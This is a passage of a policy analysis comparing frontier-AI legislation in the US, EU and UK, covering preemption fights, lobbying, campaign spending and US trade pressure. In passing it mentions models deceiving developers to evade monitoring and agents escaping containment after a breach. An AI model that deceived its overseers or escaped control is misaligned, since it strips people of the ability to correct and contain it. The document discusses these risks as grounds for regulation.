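State laws on frontier models, though, are hardly a patchwork. The California, New York and Illinois laws share their thresholds and most of their duties, and the large developers with the heavier duties have the resources to compare three similar statutes.

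Defenders of state laws also point out that Congress has offered nothing in their place. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" because they have tried several approaches, and Congress can now see which ones attracted support. CSIS still wants a federal law eventually, as do many state officials. A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 for comprehensive rules on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

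The main disagreement is over whether a federal law should set minimum standards that states may exceed or bar states from setting stricter rules. A coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked senators for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further. Minimum standards would protect people in states with no AI law, but they would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

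### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would require developers to report on their risks to CAISI, which would license independent organisations to check the largest developers. In exchange, it would preempt state regulation of model development for three years, though states could still regulate how models are used, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

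Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would override the three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three, which seems more likely, since those laws regulate developers. Some of the draft's definitions were also narrower than those in state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft's "critical safety incidents" did not include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much.

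In July the sponsors introduced a revised version as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department and three levels of duties. The highest level would apply to developers with revenues above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. A licensed outside organisation would have to assess their safeguards continuously. The bill also restored deception to the list of reportable incidents.

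The July bill would have created an emergency power to stop a model. Suppose an assessor finds that a model could soon help someone cause mass deaths:

1. The assessor has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
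3. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on new findings.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. This power would have let officials act faster than under the EU's usual procedure and, unlike a product recall, would clearly have covered a model that a company used only internally. It would also have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it might have ruled out another sudden export directive like the one against Anthropic.

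The bill would still stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reported that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause after criticism, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

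After the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped a committee would begin amending the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still pending in committee that month (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again combined with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

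### Three stronger bills

By early December members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

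The SAFE AI Act draft would instead put government evaluators inside companies and require models to be tested before release or internal use. It would hold developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

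| Proposal | Who would regulate | Could it block a model? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | CAISI, with licensed outside assessors | The GW Regulatory Studies Center's outline mentions no such power | No state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An under secretary in the Commerce Department | Yes, by temporary emergency order | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |
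| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, by refusing approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Yes, before release or in an emergency | Stronger laws survive |

Dropping preemption removed the provision that many Republicans and companies most wanted in a federal law. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy praises the bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her position shows that a Republican can oppose preemption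 on grounds of states' rights, but a majority would require many more Republicans to do the same.

Even the shutdown requirement from SB 1047 has returned. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

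### Companies and regulatory capture

AI companies want one national standard but disagree about how strict it should be. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has asked for federal rules, while Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have mostly fought new duties. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in November 2026 its leaders called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

Opponents of regulation accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting rules or regulators to serve a company's interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the charge in 2025. He repeated it in late 2026 after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This version of the charge is that Anthropic wants strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, which resembles Vance's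 argument in Paris.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could even make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous release.

Sacks's version does not fit the frontier bills very well, because a start-up would have to spend billions before it faced the same burden as Anthropic. Hashim's version is harder to dismiss, because a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws would save the largest companies money and let them tell the public that the government was supervising them.

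### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

The disagreement among companies extended to elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favoured light, uniform national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That month the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

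These sums date from early in the campaign, when Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Money on this scale can influence legislators even if it changes no votes. The cryptocurrency industry showed how in 2024, when its main fund spent more than $130 million, largely on advertisements that never mentioned cryptocurrency. A member of Congress who supports a strict AI bill may likewise face advertisements about crime or immigration.

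Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups well, although AI did not seem to have decided many races outside some local contests and ballot measures. The results are therefore better evidence of the limits of the industry's money than of how much voters care about frontier models. Hashim and colleagues expect much more spending on the 2028 elections.

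All unfinished bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will control the committees that had not acted on the FRONTIER Act, but they will normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then President Trump's signature. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after Trump signed it, which would be July 2028 if he signed it in January.

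## Political obstacles in the EU and the UK

The EU passed a binding law on frontier models while the US Congress was still debating one, but in 2026 it postponed the part that affects the most companies. The British government promised a law in 2024 but has not introduced a bill. Politicians in both places feared that regulation would slow economic growth, and both faced an American administration that disliked their rules. American pressure seems to have had more effect in London than in Brussels, at least on AI.

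### France, Germany and Italy against the model rules

In November 2023, weeks before negotiators settled the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of it. Reuters obtained their joint paper, which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits and face no penalties at first, though governments could add some later if companies broke the codes. The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

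Two start-ups had a lot to gain from this. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral AI in Paris. Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg had just announced a funding round of about $500 million from investors including Bosch and SAP. Their governments hoped they would rival OpenAI, and both companies warned that heavy obligations on models would stop them from catching up.

The European Parliament's negotiators refused to give up the rules, so the three governments failed to block them. The governments got more of what they wanted on the details, such as the light duties for most models and the role of a voluntary code.

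In late February 2024, less than four weeks after the member states endorsed the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP who had worked on the Act, complained that the talk of European champions had been a front for American technology companies. That was probably unfair to Mistral, which had its own reasons to want light rules and sold Microsoft only a tiny stake. But American developers would have benefited from the three governments' proposal at least as much as European ones.

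### Draghi's diagnosis

The competitiveness argument gained much more authority in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report that the Commission had requested. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and that about 70 per cent of foundation models since 2017 came from the US. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US.

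Draghi blamed regulation, among other things. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. A company that sells in all 27 countries may have to satisfy several of these regulators. He also warned that the AI Act might overlap or conflict with data protection law.

Draghi's evidence shows a large gap between Europe and America, but it cannot show that the AI Act caused the gap. The Act had entered into force less than six weeks before his report, and no company yet had any duties under it. Draghi also wrote at length about expensive energy, scarce investment and the barriers between national markets. A founder who moves to California because investors there offer more money would still move if the EU repealed the Act.

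Draghi's argument is better when applied to the future, because even a modest extra cost is harder for Europe to absorb if it starts far behind. He drew that conclusion himself in September 2025 and called for a pause in the high-risk rules until officials understood their drawbacks.

### The pause letters of 2025

By then companies had been asking for a pause for months. In a letter on 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. The latter were due to apply a month later. General Catalyst, an American investment firm, led the campaign behind the letter. A group of founders and investors had made a similar request a few days before, as had a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta.

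The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. The rules for AI models took effect on 2 August as planned. On 19 November, however, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| What the July letter asked for | What the companies got |
|---|---|
| Two more years before the high-risk rules apply | 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, and 12 months for AI in regulated products |
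| Two more years before the rules for general-purpose models apply | No delay |

The companies succeeded where a practical problem supported their case. The standards for high-risk systems were late, and the Commission would have had to deal with that even without letters from chief executives. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, was ready in time.

Lobbying probably affected how far the Commission went beyond a simple delay. Raposo points out that officials described the Omnibus as "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness", which suggested they had taken Draghi's advice. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers every digital law, so it is little evidence of how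 much lobbying targeted the AI Act, but no consumer group or trade union has a budget close to that size.

### Who voted for the Omnibus, and who objected

The MEPs Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, and Michael McNamara, of the liberals, steered the Omnibus through Parliament. In the final vote in June 2026, about 65 per cent of those who took part supported it, and three times as many abstained as voted against.

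The 2 August deadline helped the Omnibus's supporters because almost nobody was ready for it. Members who disliked the text had to weigh their objections against that deadline, which may be why so many abstained and so few voted no.

In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter against the Commission's plans, calling the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their criticism concerned a companion proposal on data protection, but they also objected to the AI part. They said the Commission was reopening a law before most of it had applied, without first carrying out a full impact assessment, and that people treated unfairly by a hiring or credit program would have to wait longer for protection.

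Critics also objected to a less visible proposal by the Commission to drop a registration duty. Under the original Act, a company that decides its system is not high-risk, although the system is used in a listed area, has to enter that decision in a public database. Without this duty, outsiders would have had no way to find out which companies had excused themselves. The Parliament and the Council restored registration in a simpler form, so the objections had some effect.

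### Britain's promised bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government repeated in vaguer terms Labour's election promise of binding rules for frontier developers, but none of the bills it listed was on AI. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would follow within the next year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

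Ministers then delayed the bill repeatedly. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that they had done so to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and that they feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a larger bill that would also deal with copyright. Musicians, authors and film-makers were fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on their work without permission. What had been a short bill about a handful of developers now depended on settling that bitter dispute.

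A plan for compulsory tests lapsed in the last months of Keir Starmer's government. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a speaker said the government was motivated by a fear of "impeding growth" and saw Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker pointed out that ministers were willing to legislate on cybersecurity but had hesitated over AI safety.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). They had not used it by mid-October. Its focus on illegal content also makes it a poor basis for rules on dangers such as a model escaping from a test.

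### The end of the technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in his first week. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes where its work on AI went:

| Subject | New home |
|---|---|
| AISI and a task force to support the prime minister | The new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
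| AI adoption and frontier technologies | The business department |
| Oversight of Ofcom, and a team that builds AI tools for government | The culture department |

The government argued that technology affects the whole economy, so no single department should be responsible for it. Burnham also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet. AISI gained a place at the centre of government, which could help it if the prime minister takes an interest.

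It is less clear who would write a bill. Ball doubts that the minister nominally in charge of AI oversees much of this work from day to day. One consultant who works closely with the government had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that, by September, ministers had admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. The reorganisation coincided with the summer's escaped agents, which might have given a working department its best opportunity in years to propose a law.

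On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face breach. Her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, was taking what she called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and ARIA. Nothing in the letter suggests that Clifford acted improperly, but an adviser's move to a developer makes it harder for the public to trust that the government's caution about regulation is independent of the industry.

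### A minister who would "legislate wherever necessary"

At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan gave an unusual reason for not legislating. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

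John Buyers, a lawyer Breese interviewed, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, not a ban. A bigger problem is that the argument applies only to training in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images had to drop the training claim in its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the country. The models British customers use are mostly trained in the United States, and they can do as much damage in Britain as models trained locally.

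On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that the UK government would use frontier AI more widely to defend its computers, after two pilots found and fixed over a thousand potential weaknesses. Officials would also prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, look at how to collect reports of near misses, and support the new field of AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they built and tested a model. Ministers would consider adding protections to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

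In the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told MPs the same day that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. But almost everything on the list would strengthen the government or the victims of an attack, and none of it immediately required developers to do anything.

In his speech that day, Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created the first four factory inspectors because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that expertise matters as much as legislation. The comparison also weakens his argument, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills and AISI has no equivalent right.

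A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed something firmer, an amendment to the cyber bill, to be followed by detailed regulations and consultation with industry. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat. In a comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), Smith interprets the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, ministers may get part of what they had refused to seek in an AI law through a cybersecurity law instead. How much they get will depend on the regulations.

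### Ten gaps and five approaches

The Commons business committee held the first hearing of its inquiry the day after the October announcement. Former employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said that Parliament could not let companies "unleash dangers they cannot control".

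*Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. For nearly all of them, some comparable rule already exists elsewhere or will soon take effect.

| Gap in Britain | A comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | California's definition of catastrophic risk |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Article 92 of the EU's AI Act |
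| No independent verification of safety claims | Yearly audits in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Too few controls on training, containment and internal use | California's rules on risks from internal use |
| No safety evidence required before release | The EU Code's report on each model |
| No mandatory incident reports | Duties in the EU and California |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The European Commission's power to order a withdrawal |
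| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The EU's duties for open models with systemic risk |
| Weak liability and redress | The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026 |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | The EU's directive and California's SB 53 |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes combining five approaches, because it does not think one statute could fill all these gaps: targeted laws against known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty would be the largest change. A targeted law lists what a company must do, and may miss a danger that nobody foresaw. Under a duty to prevent harm, the company has to look for such dangers itself, although it may not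 know until a court case whether it did enough.

These duties would need a regulator to enforce them, and the committee stresses that AISI is not one. AISI's arrangements are voluntary, so nothing guarantees action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee also uses the growth argument in favour of regulation. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and says that this could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure uses the top of the range, and the bottom gives roughly £120 billion. The committee argues that Britain will get the benefit only if people and businesses trust AI enough to use it, and that escaped agents have damaged that trust. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which need reassurance before they buy, but less so for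 consumers, since more than a billion people already use AI with very little regulation.

### The answer from ministers

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on 6 December, less than three weeks after the committee reported and before any formal reply was due. He told the BBC that a legal step would be difficult if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed compulsory independent testing before release, and said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. The *Guardian* reported that officials also worried that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

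Others in the British state had been asking for more. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had recently said in a speech that testing AI before release should become normal. AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours.

Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is hard to accept as it stands, because California, a US state, has passed one. But Britain has less leverage than California, where the developers are based, or the EU, which has about 450 million people. Britain has fewer than 70 million, so a company could more easily decide to do without British customers. The committee concedes that most of the developers are based in the US and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

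Reynolds's fear has precedents. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months later than in Britain and America because of questions from a privacy regulator. Anthropic released its Claude chatbot in the EU in May 2024, ten months later than in Britain. Meta withheld some of its open models from the EU altogether. But most of these absences were temporary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since signed the EU's Code and continued to sell in Europe. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Google DeepMind's headquarters in London also give Britain an advantage that Reynolds did not mention.

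### From a fine in Brussels to visa bans in Washington

The US government has objected most loudly to European rules on online platforms. The clearest example of a US response to these rules came after the European Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million. |
| 16 December 2025 | The US trade representative threatens fees or restrictions on European service companies, and names SAP, Spotify, Mistral and others. |
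| 23 December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans from the US. |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens a new case against X, over Grok. |
| July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's remedies for some of the original breaches. |
| 24 September 2026 | The US Justice Department applies to support X's court challenge to the fine. |

Thierry Breton, the best known of the five, was a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act and left office more than a year before the fine. The other four ran campaign groups. Two led HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. Clare Melford headed the Global Disinformation Index in Britain, and Imran Ahmed headed the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which a few weeks later estimated the number of sexualised Grok images. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor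 Americans. Ahmed lived legally in the US, and a federal judge quickly blocked the government from detaining him.

The bans could make researchers and campaigners more reluctant to criticise American platforms, though they could not change the fine. Regulators depend on such people for evidence. Any loss of evidence is hard to measure because nobody can count the reports that people decide not to write.

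Tariffs gave Washington more leverage. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs against any country with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers they should revise their digital rules if they wanted lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The US Supreme Court weakened these threats in February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, though he has other trade powers.

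Britain risked losing a technology deal with the US. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment. By mid-December the US had suspended the deal. The reported reasons included Britain's tax on large digital companies, its food standards and its online rules. Less than a month later Ofcom opened its investigation into X. Ministers have since gone further in regulating platforms by announcing a social media ban for under-16s. In his October speech, Narayan boasted of the ban and of having stood up to "the richest man in the world".

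### Did the pressure change a rule?

In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. US pressure has not had such a clear success against any EU or British platform law.

The evidence that American pressure has weakened EU rules on AI is mixed. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice, but the Commission still published the Code three months later. On 11 February 2025, however, the day Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive. The directive would have made it easier for people to prove in court that an AI system had harmed them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive, not because of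 American pressure. The timing looks suspicious but proves little, because the directive had been stuck for two years and the Commission had probably begun preparing its work programme well before the speech.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that pressure from Washington and large technology companies had contributed to the plan to delay parts of the AI Act. That pressure may have played a part, but late standards alone would have been enough to explain the delay, and the rules that American frontier developers cared about most were not delayed.

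Britain's lack of an AI law is the strongest example of American influence. The government reportedly first delayed the bill to align with Trump, and in December 2026 a cabinet minister cited the loss of American models as a reason not to legislate. He had reason to worry, because Byrne had observed in July that the US had delayed British access to advanced models (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026), and AISI then went 17 days without access in the autumn. These events showed ministers what the US might do, so it did not need to threaten Britain over a bill.

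Britain probably held firm on platforms and gave way on AI partly because X cannot easily punish Britain by leaving, whereas British companies, hospitals and intelligence agencies increasingly want the newest models. Voters can also see the harm social media does to children, so a minister who gave way to Elon Musk would lose public support, but few voters would notice that the government had not introduced a bill on model testing.

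In the long term, Narayan wants to make Britain harder to cut off. He told the business committee in July that the government had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips, was seeking several suppliers, and would focus on fields where Britain could become hard to replace, such as chip design and AI for science. He ruled out spending large amounts of public money on a British frontier language model. The plan may work over a decade, but it leaves Britain dependent on American models during the years when the committee thinks a law is most urgent.

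### The case for caution, and who benefits from it

There is good evidence that technology regulation can do damage. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied Google's app store after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. They found that about a third of the apps disappeared and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps were probably worthless, and some may have abused people's data, but others would have become useful products. People rarely blame regulators for a product that never existed, so regulators have a bias towards making too many rules.

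Lawmakers can also choose the wrong target, as the Commission did when its 2021 draft left out general-purpose models. A government that waits can copy what works. Britain could now choose among the EU's Code, California's disclosure rules and Illinois's audits with some knowledge of each, which it could not have done in 2024.

The same data protection law shows that a strict rule can protect large incumbents. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect, and that the market became more concentrated, with Google losing less than its smaller rivals.

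Light regulation can also meet political obstacles. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee thought that Britain had become too focused on a narrow view of safety and should do more to take advantage of AI, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords, 2024), also warned about regulatory capture. Developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that favoured them. The committee wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to add safeguards inside its own technology department.

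The argument that regulation harms growth is strongest against the EU's high-risk rules, under which thousands of small suppliers would have to pay for assessments and paperwork. A law covering only a few frontier developers would put no new duties on a British company that builds a product on someone else's model. The largest developers would bear most of the costs that they or their investors cite when warning that frontier rules will crush start-ups.
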